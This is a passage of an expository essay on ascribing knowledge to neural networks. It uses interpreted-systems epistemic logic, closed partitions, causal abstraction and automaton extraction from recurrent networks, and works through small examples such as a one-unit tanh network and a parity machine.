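# Finite-state abstractions of neural networks as a basis for ascribing knowledge

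## How a machine's state can count as knowing something

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge. Its central operator, K, turns a statement φ into Kφ, "the agent knows that φ". Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) laid much of the groundwork, with human knowers in mind. In the 1980s computer scientists applied the logic to processors, robots and digital circuits. Designers of such systems already said that a process knows the other side is ready once the acknowledgement comes in. This is only a figure of speech unless someone specifies what condition of a machine makes "it knows φ" true.

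The usual answer requires a set of histories that the machine might be going through and a rule for when two moments in those histories are indistinguishable to the machine. This rule is hard to specify for an artificial neural network, because the network's internal condition is a list of real numbers and nothing in the network marks which differences between two such lists matter. A finite-state abstraction is one way to supply the rule. It sorts the lists into finitely many groups and treats each group as a single state. However, whether "the network knows φ" is true can then depend on how the lists are sorted.

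### Runs, points and the operator K

The standard framework is called interpreted systems. According to Lomuscio and Penczek's *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2015), several groups developed it independently in the 1980s, and the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*, by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, made it popular.

A compact version of the definitions comes from Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*. A global state is a snapshot of everything at one instant. It consists of a local state for each agent and a state of the environment, which takes in whatever is left over, such as messages in transit. A run is one complete history, with a global state for each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A system is a set of runs: all the histories that could occur. A point is a pair (ρ, t), meaning time t in run ρ. An interpreted system is a system plus a table that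 fixes which basic facts hold at which points. The agent's local state is the part of the global state that the modeller credits to the agent, and knowledge depends on that part alone:

> The agent knows φ at the point (ρ, t) exactly when φ holds at every point (ρ′, t′) of the system where the agent has the same local state as at (ρ, t).

The two times t and t′ may differ. An agent whose local state contains no clock can fail to know what time it is.

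*'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic* (Sergot, 2008) works through a standard small example, the bit transmission problem. A sender must get one bit to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages but never corrupts them. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver sends nothing until it has the bit, then sends acknowledgements forever. The sender has four local states (0, 1, "0 and acknowledged", "1 and acknowledged") and the receiver has three ("nothing yet", 0, 1). Only six of the twelve combinations can occur.

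In the combination where the bit is 0, the receiver has it, and no acknowledgement has come back, the receiver's local state is 0. The bit is 0 in every possible combination where the receiver has that local state, so the receiver knows that the bit is 0. The sender's local state is also 0, but it would be 0 even if every message so far had been lost, so the sender does not know that the receiver has the bit. Once an acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows that the receiver has the bit and that the receiver knows its value. The receiver never learns that the sender knows this, because the receiver's local state is the same whether or not its acknowledgements get through.

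Before any message arrives, the receiver knows that the bit is 0 or 1 but does not know which. Knowing φ is different from knowing whether φ. An agent knows whether φ when it knows either φ or its negation, written Kφ ∨ K¬φ. The formula K(φ ∨ ¬φ), by contrast, is true of every agent at every point, so ascribing it to a machine is uninformative. A machine that does not know φ may be in a state that rules φ out, in which case it knows whether φ, or in a state compatible with both φ and ¬φ, in which case it does not. In an example from Lomuscio and Penczek, two trains share a tunnel under a working signal. A train inside the tunnel knows that the other train is not in it, but a train outside does not know whether the other one is inside.

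What a machine's state knows depends on the set of runs under study, even if the machine itself is physically the same. Moses illustrates this with a bed lamp. A switch in the OFF position knows that the lamp is dark. In the ON position, it knows that the lamp is shining if and only if no run in the system contains a burnt-out bulb or a faulty cord.

### Correlation instead of stored sentences

The situated-automata approach analyses a machine's knowledge as a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment over time. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) presents it as an alternative to the conception then current in artificial intelligence, which Rosenschein called the interpreted-symbolic-structures approach. Under that older approach, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence of a formal language, or if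 the rules of some logical system derive such a sentence from others that the state encodes. In the situated-automata approach, the designer uses logic to describe the machine, but the logic need not occur inside it.

The idea gets its precise form in a later technical report. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, start from a set of "worlds", which are runs under another name, and from "locations" in the machine, such as registers, each of which has a value at each time. If location a has the value v, then the total information in a is the set of all world-time pairs at which a has that value:

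M_a(v) = {(w, t) : w(a, t) = v}.

The location carries the information that φ when φ holds at every pair in this set. This is the definition of K, with the location's value replacing the local state.

One of Rosenschein and Kaelbling's examples concerns the age of a man called Fred. A location holds a validity bit and a whole number n, and the setting (1, n) means that Fred is at least n years old. The designer's background theory, which exists only at design time, includes the rule that eighteen-year-olds can vote. From these, a compiler can derive a second location, a single bit that is on when the validity bit is on and n is at least 18. Whenever that bit is on, Fred can vote, so the bit carries the information that Fred can vote. The finished circuit contains a comparison and an AND gate, but no sentence about voting, and it never performs an inference. Rosenschein and Kaelbling wanted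 this for speed. Infinitely many statements follow from one stored value, and a robot that had to derive them one at a time would be too slow, whereas a circuit can update the value in constant time.

A year after Rosenschein's paper, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi compared the two approaches in *What Can Machines Know?* and built their theory on the second. They call its notion of knowledge external, meaning that the machine cannot answer questions based on what it knows in this sense, but a designer can use the notion to reason about the machine from outside. Sergot calls this a bird's-eye notion of knowledge.

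The best reason to call this knowledge, and not just information, is a theorem that Moses calls the knowledge of preconditions principle. Suppose that an agent's local state always settles whether the agent performs a certain action, and that the agent never performs the action unless φ holds. Then the agent never performs it without knowing φ. If it did, there would be another point with the same local state where φ was false, and the agent would act there too, which contradicts the second assumption. A cash machine that pays out only to customers with enough money in their accounts must therefore know, when it pays, that the customer has the money. If its line to the bank is down, it has to refuse even a solvent customer. This is true even if the machine's specification never mentions knowledge. The theorem ties the external notion of knowledge to what a machine can reliably do, which is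 a good part of what people want the word to capture.

The correlational view is attractive for neural networks because their internal states can correlate with facts whatever format those states take. On the older view, it is hard even to begin to say what a network knows, because a trained network does not come with a database of sentences, and there is no agreed formal language in which its weights or activations are written.

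Besides the oddity about switches, this approach has the drawback that the correlation must be perfect over the whole system. Whatever an agent knows in this sense is true by definition, so the framework cannot describe a machine that "knows" something false because a sensor broke. If the sensor is broken in even one run of the system, the machine lacks that knowledge at every point that shares the broken run's local state, including points where the sensor works. Rosenschein worked with Michal Irani on a probabilistic version, which weakens "at every point" to "at most points". Information from different components then no longer reliably combines. In the strict version, if one component carries the information that φ and another carries the information that ψ, the two together carry both. This fails with probabilities because, as Rosenschein and Kaelbling point out, a condition can be highly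 probable given the state of one component and highly improbable given the states of the others.

### Logical omniscience

The best-known objection is the problem of logical omniscience. Suppose the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ. Then both hold at every point where the agent is in its current local state, so ψ holds at all those points too, and the agent knows ψ. The agent also knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold at every point. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) states the problem in its general form, that an agent who knows φ knows all the consequences of φ, and credits Hintikka with first identifying it.

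Under this definition, the lamp switch knows every theorem of arithmetic, since theorems are true at all points. A computer that stores a message under ordinary public-key encryption, along with the public key, also knows the original text, because the encrypted message and the key together determine it uniquely. Recovering the text might nonetheless take longer than the age of the universe. Moses accepts that the definition ignores how hard it is to compute what one knows.

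Logicians have several ways to weaken K so that this no longer follows. Halpern and Pucella compare four in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. The first lists the formulas that the agent knows. The second requires the agent to be "aware" of φ as well. The third gives the agent an algorithm and counts φ as known when the algorithm returns "yes". The fourth admits impossible worlds, in which contradictions may be true, so that consequences no longer carry over. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) argues that awareness added to ordinary K-knowledge may still fall short of explicit knowledge. Each of the four approaches requires something beyond the local state (a list, an awareness set, an algorithm or extra worlds), which somebody would also have to find in a trained network.

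The sentence-based view fully avoids closure only in its strictest version, on which the machine knows just the sentences it has stored. That version credits the machine with very little knowledge. If the machine also knows whatever its rules can derive from those sentences, then it again knows every consequence the rules reach, however long the derivation.

Fagin and colleagues reply that the principle is controversial as an account of human reasoners but harmless for the external notion. This seems right as long as readers take the result only in the external sense. "The network knows φ" then means that the network's state, together with the facts about which runs are possible, implies φ. It does not mean that any later part of the network uses or could use φ.

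### A network with one number for its state

Finite automata are the simplest machines to which this applies. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. Many automata also attach an output to each state. Moses remarks that it is often natural to take such a machine's state as its local state. Finite automata also forget, because remembering everything requires room for ever longer histories. Fagin and colleagues describe the finite-state machine as the canonical example of a machine without that room.

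A recurrent neural network resembles an automaton in that it reads inputs one at a time and updates its internal state after each one. But its state is an activation vector, a list of real numbers, one for each unit. To get an automaton from the network, one needs a partition, a division of the activation vectors into non-overlapping cells. The map that sends each vector to the name of its cell is an abstraction, and the names are the abstract states.

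A network with a single unit is enough to show how this works. Let its state be one number h, which starts at 0. At each step the network receives a signal x, which is −1, 0 or +1, and replaces h by

h′ = tanh(2h + 3x).

The function tanh squeezes every real number into the range between −1 and 1; it is increasing, and tanh(−y) = −tanh(y). The output is the sign of h. The system consists of one run for each infinite sequence of signals. Two facts about the signals will serve as test cases:

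- p: the last non-zero signal was +1.
- r: the signal just received was +1.

Both count as false before the first signal arrives, and p stays false for as long as all signals have been 0.

Now divide the states into three cells: P = [0.76, 1], N = [−1, −0.76] and Z = {0}. To see where a whole cell goes under a given signal, it suffices to compute where its endpoints go, because tanh is increasing. This is interval arithmetic. Take P and the signal −1. As h runs from 0.76 to 1, the sum 2h − 3 runs from −1.48 to −1, and tanh of that runs from about −0.901 to −0.762. The whole of P therefore lands inside N. The other cases go the same way (the bounds below are rounded outwards):

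| Current cell | Signal −1 | Signal 0 | Signal +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P = [0.76, 1] | [−0.902, −0.761], inside N | [0.908, 0.965], inside P | [0.999, 1], inside P |
| Z = {0} | −0.995, in N | 0, in Z | 0.995, in P |
| N = [−1, −0.76] | [−1, −0.999], inside N | [−0.965, −0.908], inside N | [0.761, 0.902], inside P |

The network starts in Z, and the current cell and the next signal always determine which of the three cells it enters next, which makes this a closed partition. The network therefore never leaves the three cells, and values strictly between 0 and 0.76, or between −0.76 and 0, never occur. The cell also determines the output, so a three-state automaton tracks the network exactly for input sequences of any length.

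The three-state description is exact for this network with this start state, but it leaves little margin for change. The bound 0.76 works because tanh(1) is about 0.7616. With a bound of 0.77 the table would be wrong, because a long string of +1 signals followed by a −1 takes the network only to about −0.762. The cell Z is even more sensitive. Near 0 the map h′ = tanh(2h) roughly doubles h at each step, so a network started at 0.000001 instead of 0 would drift towards P even if every signal were 0.

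The columns of the table show that a signal of +1 always leads to P, a signal of −1 always leads to N, and a 0 leaves the cell unchanged. The network is therefore in P exactly when the last non-zero signal was +1, in N exactly when it was −1, and in Z exactly when there has been none. The fact p is true at every point with cell P and false at every point with cell N or Z. If the network's local state is its current cell, then it knows p in P and knows that p is false in N and Z, so it knows whether p at every moment of every run. The preconditions principle also implies that the network knows p whenever it outputs a plus sign, because it does so only when p holds and its cell determines its output.

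The result is different for r. In N and Z, the last signal cannot have been +1, so the network knows that r is false. In P, it does not know whether r is true, because the histories (+1, +1) and (+1, 0) both end in P, but r is true after the first and false after the second.

But the state h is about 0.9999 after (+1, +1) and about 0.963 after (+1, 0). If the local state is the number itself, what is true at one of these points no longer affects what the machine knows at the other. The raw activation retains almost the whole input history, but the abstraction discards the difference between these two values. Rosenschein and Kaelbling describe mapping as a form of forgetting. When a function sends two values to one, and the first was correlated with one proposition and the second with another, the merged value carries only the information that one or the other holds.

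Under the definition of K, whether this network knows, after (+1, +1), that it has just received a +1 depends on how its local state is defined. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* describes the local state as the key aspect of interpreted systems that makes it possible to ascribe knowledge, and the literature leaves the choice of local state to the modeller. Moses suggests, as a rule of thumb, that it should contain the local information the agent may use in deciding what to do. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses describe a range of options for a processor. At one end, its local state is its complete history, which gives the finest possible distinctions. At the other, its local state is the same at all points, and it still knows every fact that holds throughout the system. The machine's internal state falls between the two. Halpern and Moses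 hold that there is no unique correct answer to what a processor knows, and that the right choice of local state depends on the application.

This freedom does little harm for a processor, because an engineer designed its states and can say what they are. Nobody designed the states of a trained network. Training produces weights that determine how one activation vector leads to the next, but it doesn't produce a list of states. In the one-unit example, a few lines of interval arithmetic were enough to find three cells that fit exactly. But with those cells as its states, the network doesn't count as knowing r, even though its single activation value determines whether r is true.

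## When a group of activation patterns behaves like a single state

The cells P, N and Z have a property that most divisions of activation vectors lack: the current cell and the next signal fix the next cell. To state this for any machine, write δ(s, a) for the state that follows state s under input a. A partition of the states is closed when

> for any two states s and t in the same cell and any input a, δ(s, a) and δ(t, a) also share a cell.

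Balasubramanian and Garg (2013) use the term "closed" in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Systems using Fused State Machines*. Gaži and Rovan (2007) call the same condition the substitution property in *Assisted Problem Solving and Decompositions of Finite Automata*, and *On Krohn-Rhodes theory for semiautomata* (2020) calls such partitions admissible. *Closed Partition Lattice and Machine Decomposition* (2002) credits the theory to Hartmanis and Stearns. If the condition holds for single inputs, it also holds for strings, since a string is a sequence of inputs.

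Closure makes it possible to build a machine whose states are the cells. On input a, the machine moves from cell C to the cell that contains δ(s, a), which is the same cell for every state s in C.

Now we cut P into two cells at 0.93. After the signals −1, +1, the example network is at about 0.766. A 0 takes it to 0.911, and another 0 takes it to 0.949. The first two numbers are in the lower cell and the third is in the upper cell, so a 0 sometimes leaves the network in the lower cell and sometimes moves it out. To predict which will happen, an observer needs the number itself, which the cells were supposed to replace.

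This is why closure is the first test for calling a group of activation patterns a state. At the chosen level of description, a state should summarize everything in the past that affects what happens next. The definition of K can be applied to any grouping, including the one cut at 0.93. But if the grouping isn't closed, the results describe a label that the observer must keep recomputing from the activations, rather than a condition that the machine carries from one step to the next.

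### The coarsest grouping that predicts the outputs

A second way to define states uses only the machine's behaviour. Two input histories u and v are Nerode equivalent if, for every string w, including the empty one, the machine gives the same output after u followed by w as it does after v followed by w.

Suppose a machine reads a binary number digit by digit and reports whether the number so far is divisible by 3. The histories 1 and 10 both get the answer "no". But appending a 1 to each gives 11 (three) and 101 (five), and only three is divisible by 3, so the two histories are not equivalent. The histories fall into three classes, one for each remainder after division by 3.

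The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, concerns machines with yes-or-no outputs. A finite automaton can produce the required answers if and only if there are finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton then has one state per class and is unique up to the names of its states. No finite automaton can check whether brackets balance, because each number of unclosed brackets needs a different completion and so has its own class.

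The relation carries over from histories to states. Histories that lead to the same state are always equivalent, since the state fixes all later behaviour. Call two reachable states equivalent, then, when no future input makes their outputs differ. The resulting partition is the behavioural quotient, and two short arguments show what is special about it:

- It is closed and respects outputs. If some string w separated δ(s, a) from δ(t, a), then the string a followed by w would separate s from t. And equivalent states have the same output now, because w may be empty.
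- It is the coarsest partition of this kind. Take any closed partition whose cells each have a single output. Two states in one cell still share a cell after any input string, so their outputs never differ, so they are equivalent. Every cell therefore lies inside a cell of the behavioural quotient.

A simple procedure called partition refinement, described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), finds the groups of states in a finite machine that behave like a single state. It starts by grouping states that have the same outputs. It then splits any group whose members go to different groups under some input, and repeats this until nothing splits. The textbook's example is a machine that detects 010 or 110 and resets after three digits. It has seven states: Reset, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only 01 and 11 can lead to a detection on the next digit, so they form one group and the other five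 form another. The states 0 and 1 then split off, because a 1 takes them into the detecting group. Finally, Reset splits from 00 and 10. The four remaining states don't record the first digit, because it doesn't affect detection.

In the example network the procedure stops immediately. Grouping by the sign of h gives P, N and Z, and the earlier table shows that this grouping is closed. These three cells are therefore the behavioural quotient when the output is the sign of h. If the output were only "positive" or "not positive", Z and N would merge, and in the merged cell the network would no longer know whether any non-zero signal had arrived. If the output were the exact value of h, almost no two histories would be equivalent, and the quotient would be about as fine as the raw activations.

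### Several closed groupings of one machine

Closure alone leaves many candidate partitions. The partition that puts all states in one cell is closed, and so is the one that gives each state its own cell. There are usually others in between, and they may support different conclusions about what the machine knows.

Suppose a machine reads zeros and ones and stores whether it has read an even or odd number of ones and which symbol it read last. It has four states, (even, 0), (odd, 0), (even, 1) and (odd, 1), and starts in (even, 0). Each new symbol replaces the stored one, and a 1 also flips the parity.

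If the states are grouped by the parity of the number of ones read so far, the grouping is closed, because the next parity depends only on the current parity and the next symbol. Grouping the states by last symbol is also closed, because the next symbol alone determines the next cell. The machine always knows whether the number of ones is even under the parity grouping, but not under the last-symbol grouping, where the histories 1 and 11 end in the same cell despite having different parities.

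| Cells | Knows whether the number of ones is even | Knows whether the last symbol was 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One cell for everything | no | no |
| By parity | yes | no |
| By last symbol | no | yes |
| Four separate states | yes | yes |

Neither of the two-cell groupings refines the other, so they can't be ranked by detail. According to a theorem in Gaži and Rovan, two smaller automata running side by side can reproduce a larger one step for step, with a different pair of their states representing each state of the larger one, exactly when the larger automaton has two non-trivial closed partitions that together separate every pair of its states. The partitions by parity and by last symbol meet that condition here, so the machine is equivalent to a parity counter running beside a one-symbol memory. Closure gives no reason to call either one *the* state.

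A grouping can fail even when it records a fact about the past. For example, one cell could contain (even, 0) and (odd, 1), and the other (odd, 0) and (even, 1). The cells then record whether the number of ones was even before the last symbol. But a 0 takes (even, 0) to itself and (odd, 1) to (odd, 0), so two states in the same cell move to different cells.

The example network also has more than one closed partition. The table of intervals shows that a 0 takes every value in P to between 0.908 and 0.965, while a +1 leads to a value below 0.903 or above 0.99. We can therefore divide P into two cells, one containing the values from 0.905 to 0.97 and the other containing the rest, which gives four cells together with N and Z. In the "rest" cell, the last signal was always +1. The network knows r after (+1, +1) with these four cells but not with the original three, even though both partitions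 are closed and predict every output.

Asking for the *coarsest* partition that respects outputs removes the ambiguity, but it makes what a machine "knows" depend on which of its internal values it displays. For example, the behavioural quotient of the parity machine groups patterns by parity if the machine displays the parity, and by last symbol if it displays the last symbol.

### Flint's digital abstraction layers

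*Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, a post by the independent researcher Alex Flint, examines a definition of knowledge built on much the same idea. The post is part of a series on what it means for knowledge to accumulate in a physical system. A digital abstraction layer groups a system's low-level configurations so that the current group predicts the next one. For a system without outside input, this grouping is a closed partition.

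Computer memory is the standard example. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but for the computer's operation these arrangements fall into two groups, "high" and "low". Anyone who knows whether each cell is high or low can work out the next instruction and its effect without knowing where the electrons are.

Another of Flint's examples comes from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a fixed rule. In one pattern, regions of many thousands of squares act as single large squares that follow the same rule. If we group configurations by the picture the large squares form, we can predict the next picture, which takes many steps of the small grid to appear. We can't predict the next group this way if we group configurations by whether each row has an even or odd number of active squares.

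Flint also cites the genome, where many arrangements of atoms count as one of four bases, so each position holds two bits. This example illustrates grouping more than prediction, since Flint gives no rule for how the current bases determine the next ones.

The candidate definition uses mutual information, which measures how many fewer yes-or-no questions, on average, are needed to identify one thing after learning another. It defines the knowledge in a region as the mutual information between the high-level configurations of a digital abstraction layer in that region and the low-level configuration of the whole system. The layer is meant to exclude inaccessible traces, such as the microscopic marks that light from an object leaves on everything it strikes. The casing of a computer carries such marks, but few people would say that the casing knows where the object is.

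Flint does not think this works, and gives a data recorder as a counterexample. A computer that stores every image from its camera has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as one that turns the images into a model of those surroundings. Processing the images adds no new observations, so it cannot increase the mutual information, and replacing them with a model usually reduces it. Yet Flint would be only mildly concerned to find a robot vacuum recording its sensor data, and much more concerned to find it using that data to derive sophisticated models of human psychology.

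The recorder passes the closure test because its current contents and the next image determine its next contents. The test therefore can't distinguish storing data from working something out. K can't either, because a recorder's state determines everything that a model computed from the recordings would determine.

A commenter on the post raised a different problem. Because the high-level configuration is a function of the low-level one, their mutual information is just the entropy of the high-level configuration, which depends on how many configurations there are and how evenly they occur. Flint had hoped that layers would explain self-knowledge by distinguishing a computer that draws a diagram of its own processor from a rock, which is trivially "a perfect map of itself", but conceded that they do not.

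The objection applies to more than self-knowledge. Because the "whole system" in the definition includes the region itself, any two layers with equal entropy get the same score, whatever they are about. If the parity machine receives fair coin flips, the parity cells and the last-symbol cells each score one bit, although they make different facts known. Closure constrains how cells follow one another, but not what they correlate with. Using K at least requires naming a fact, but K also makes some self-knowledge automatic, because an agent always knows which cell it is in.

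### Whether the network uses the distinction

Neither closure nor agreement with outputs guarantees the other. In a machine that displays parity, grouping states by the last symbol read gives closed cells, but they don't determine the display. In the 010 detector, the initial grouping by outputs determines the outputs but isn't closed. Even a grouping with both properties can track something the network doesn't use.

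Suppose a recurrent network stores the parity of the ones in its input in each of two units, a and b. Each unit updates itself from its own previous value and the input, and the output depends on a alone. The units agree in every run, so grouping activation patterns by the value of b is closed and predicts the output perfectly. But b has no effect on the output, which would stay the same even if someone overwrote b.

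Only an intervention reveals this, and the theory of causal abstraction says which interventions to make. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the network and a simpler algorithm as causal models, that is, as sets of variables with a rule that computes each from the others. An intervention overrides some of the rules. A map τ translates complete settings of the network's variables into settings of the algorithm's, and a map ω translates interventions. The algorithm is an exact abstraction when, for every intervention I in the domain of ω,

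τ(result of the network under I) = result of the algorithm under ω(I).

Closure has the same form, in that grouping and then taking a step gives the same result as taking a step and then grouping. But this must now also hold when someone has intervened to change the network's normal course. Geiger and colleagues call grouping activations into cells a value merge, and it can fail here as well. For example, if Y = X + 2 and the merge combines X = 0 and X = 1, the high-level model can no longer determine Y.

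The usual experiment is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a source input and copy the activations of some units. They then run it on a base input, replacing those units' activations with the copied ones, and make the matching swap in the algorithm. For the two-unit network, suppose the base is 11 and the source is 1. Copying b from the source changes the state of the b-automaton from even to odd, so the automaton predicts the output "odd", but the network outputs "even". When a is copied instead, the prediction matches the output.

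The experiment swaps only part of the state because a full swap would show nothing that ordinary runs do not. A recurrent network restarted from the complete state it reaches after some history does exactly what it would have done after that history. The one-unit example network allows only full swaps, so swapping its state adds nothing to ordinary runs.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task on four shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or both fail to match. The algorithm computes "first pair equal" and "second pair equal", then compares the two results. They built a network by hand in which four neurons of the first hidden layer correspond to the first comparison and four others to the second. The answer is False for the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square). When the first comparison is copied in from the source input (square, triangle, triangle,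 triangle), both the network and the algorithm switch to True. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, and over half a million ways to choose a base and two sources. They confirmed in code that the equation holds for every choice.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large models as aiming at approximate causal abstraction. The standard score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the score only measures ordinary agreement on outputs, so any extra evidence must come from swaps between different inputs.

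A high score alone does not show that the network uses the distinctions between cells. In the example network, replacing 0.9999 with 0.963 moves the state between two of the four cells but never affects an output, as the four-cell automaton predicts. We can show that the network uses a distinction only if some swap across it also changes what the network does.

A more serious worry is that the choice of what to swap can by itself make an algorithm count as an abstraction of the network. Researchers often re-encode a layer's activations with a reversible function, called the alignment map, then swap parts of the re-encoded activations and decode the result. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. Their other assumptions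 are fairly mild, the main one being that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. With non-linear maps, language models with random, untrained weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even though they cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, and that the map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. But they scored the experiments on held-out examples, so at least some of these maps can be learned.

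This is a causal version of John Kolen's objection that the observer chooses the partition. An intervention test is informative about a network's states only if the tester restricts the permitted groupings beforehand. The usual restriction is to linear maps, and some evidence supports it. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once training was complete, and their score roughly tracked the model's accuracy on the task.

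## Extracting automata from recurrent networks

Unlike the one-unit example, trained networks usually have dozens or hundreds of units, too many for anyone to work out the reachable states by hand. Researchers use algorithms that run the network on many strings and return a finite automaton. Each algorithm needs a rule for when two moments count as the same state. Geometric methods treat activation vectors as the same state if they are close together or in the same box of a grid. Query methods use the network's behaviour, and treat two input histories as leading to the same state until the algorithm finds a continuation after which the outputs differ.

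The geometric methods are older. Around 1990, researchers who trained small recurrent networks on artificial languages noticed that the activation vectors formed clumps resembling the states of the automaton that defined the language. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006) recounts how plots of these clumps became automata once researchers added the network's transitions between them. Theory also gives a reason to expect clumps. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton recognizes, and *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a 1996 proof by Casey that a recurrent network which robustly learns such a language must organize its state space to match the automaton. The theorem doesn't cover a network that gets only the short strings right.

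### Cells from a grid

Jacobsson breaks extraction into four steps: divide the state space into cells, run the network and record its states and outputs, build a transition table from the record, and minimize the resulting automaton. The classic algorithm comes from Omlin and Giles's *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). Their networks have N neurons with activations between 0 and 1. The algorithm divides each neuron's range into q equal intervals, which gives q^N cells.

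The search starts from the network's initial activation vector, whose box becomes the start state. The algorithm then feeds in each input symbol and checks which box the next vector falls in. If the box is new, it becomes a state and the search continues from it. Otherwise, the algorithm only records the transition. The search ends when every state has a transition for every symbol. The network accepts a string if the activation of a designated output neuron is above 0.5 and rejects it otherwise. After the search, the algorithm minimizes the automaton by merging all states that give the same outputs for every future input. In a worked example with two neurons and q = 3, the search visits six of the nine boxes.

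Many activation vectors can fall into the same box, and they may behave differently. Omlin and Giles use the first vector that reaches a box to represent all the others in it.

A poor division of states into cells can make a deterministic network look nondeterministic, as the example network shows. Cutting P at 0.93 again gives two cells, "low" and "high". The network is at about 0.762 after the signals −1, −1, +1 and at about 0.901 after +1, +1, −1, +1, and both values are low. An input of 0 then moves the network from 0.762 to about 0.909, which is still low, but from 0.901 to about 0.947, which is high. The same cell and the same input therefore lead to two different cells.

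Under the first-visitor rule, the low cell's representative is 0.766, the state after −1, +1. A 0 takes it to 0.911, so the table gets a transition from low to low, and the extracted automaton stays in the low state through any number of zeros. The real network leaves the low cell at the second zero, so the transition is wrong. The error doesn't affect the outputs, because the low and high states both output a plus sign, go to N on −1, and go to high on +1, and each stays where it is on 0. Minimization therefore merges them and returns the exact three-state automaton.

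The extracted automaton gets every output right, but its error matters to anyone who reads knowledge off it before minimizing it. In its low state, it is always true that the last two non-zero signals were −1 and then +1, because the only way into that state is a +1 from N. After −1, +1, 0, 0 the automaton is in the low state, which implies that the network knows this fact. But the network's actual state is then about 0.949, which is in the high cell. A single +1 from the start also leads to the high cell, and the fact is false after that history. If the cells are taken as local states, the network therefore does not know the fact.

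A second difficulty is choosing q, because different values can give different automata even after minimization, and several of these may be consistent with the whole training set. Omlin and Giles recommend starting at q = 2 and taking the first consistent automaton, which in their experiments was also always the smallest. They tested this on a language defined by a random ten-state automaton, using networks with eight neurons trained on 1,000 strings. The networks misclassified 4.59% of random strings of length 1,000. The smallest consistent automata misclassified 0.02% of them, and the other consistent automata misclassified 4.41%.

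The automaton's low error is an excellent result for recovering the language, but the error is low because the automaton does not fully match the network, which is a problem for anyone who wants to describe the network. If the network is wrong on about 4.6% of the strings and the automaton is almost never wrong, the two must disagree on roughly 4.5% of them.

### Clusters, and cells split by function

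Clustering, unlike a grid, divides the state space according to where a sample of activation vectors lies. The k-means algorithm, which Zeng and colleagues used for this in 1993, places k centres among the recorded vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. If the same input leads from one cluster to several others, the analyst can keep only the most frequent transition or keep them all as probabilities. The analyst still has to choose k, and because k-means groups vectors only by distance, it can separate vectors that lead to the same behaviour or group together vectors that lead to different behaviour.

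Jacobsson's CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor) chooses the cells by function. It works from a fixed recording of the network's states, inputs and outputs, and begins with a single cell. It then repeats the following:

1. Estimate from the recording how often each cell leads to each output and, for each input, to each next cell.
2. If the output of a cell is uncertain, label the cell's vectors by their outputs and split the cell so as to separate the labels.
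3. If the output is certain but the next cell is not, find the input for which it is most uncertain, label the vectors by the cell that follows, and split along those labels.
4. Merge cells if the recording contains no evidence that their future outputs differ.

The algorithm stops when every estimated probability is 0 or 1. The procedure is essentially partition refinement on recorded activation vectors. It uses geometry only to place boundaries between vectors that already have different labels, and one cell can consist of regions that are far apart. On the example network, CrySSMEx would therefore stop at P, N and Z, without splitting P at 0.93.

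Jacobsson tried CrySSMEx on 100 networks, each with two state units, that had learned to predict symbols in strings of up to ten a's followed by equally many b's. It extracted an eleven-state machine from every one. A regular grid typically had to be at least 40 by 40 to give a machine with the same behaviour, and that machine had between 25 and 70 states. CrySSMEx also found a 19-state machine for an untrained network with 1,000 state units in six rounds. Jacobsson says this was an easy case because the network's small random weights made the effect of old inputs fade quickly. On a system with chaotic dynamics, the splitting did not end.

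CrySSMEx has no random steps and no number of clusters to set, so the same recording and the same output categories always give the same machine. But if the network never received a certain input while its state was in a certain cell during the recording, the machine has no transition for that input from that cell. When Jacobsson recorded only ten strings of each length instead of 200, the algorithm sometimes kept merging cells it had just split.

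In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici later applied CrySSMEx to a task closer to natural language. Their network had a 1,000-unit recurrent layer and predicted the next word in a 30-word language. They recorded the network processing 200 sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". After one round, the extracted machine had five states, one for each class of predicted word, and after two it had seven. The algorithm stopped after 38 rounds. The final machine was accurate but very hard to read, and many of its states were based on little data.

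At the start of a sentence, "boy" and "boys" lead to the same state in the five-state machine but to different states in the seven-state machine. Each of those two different states still follows both singular and plural nouns, so the network does not know, in the strict sense of K, whether the last noun was plural. The word "girls", later in the sentence, leads to each of the two states half of the time, and "girl" usually leads to the same state as "boys". The frequencies show that the states are correlated with number, but K requires the correlation to be perfect.

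### Merging the states of a prefix tree

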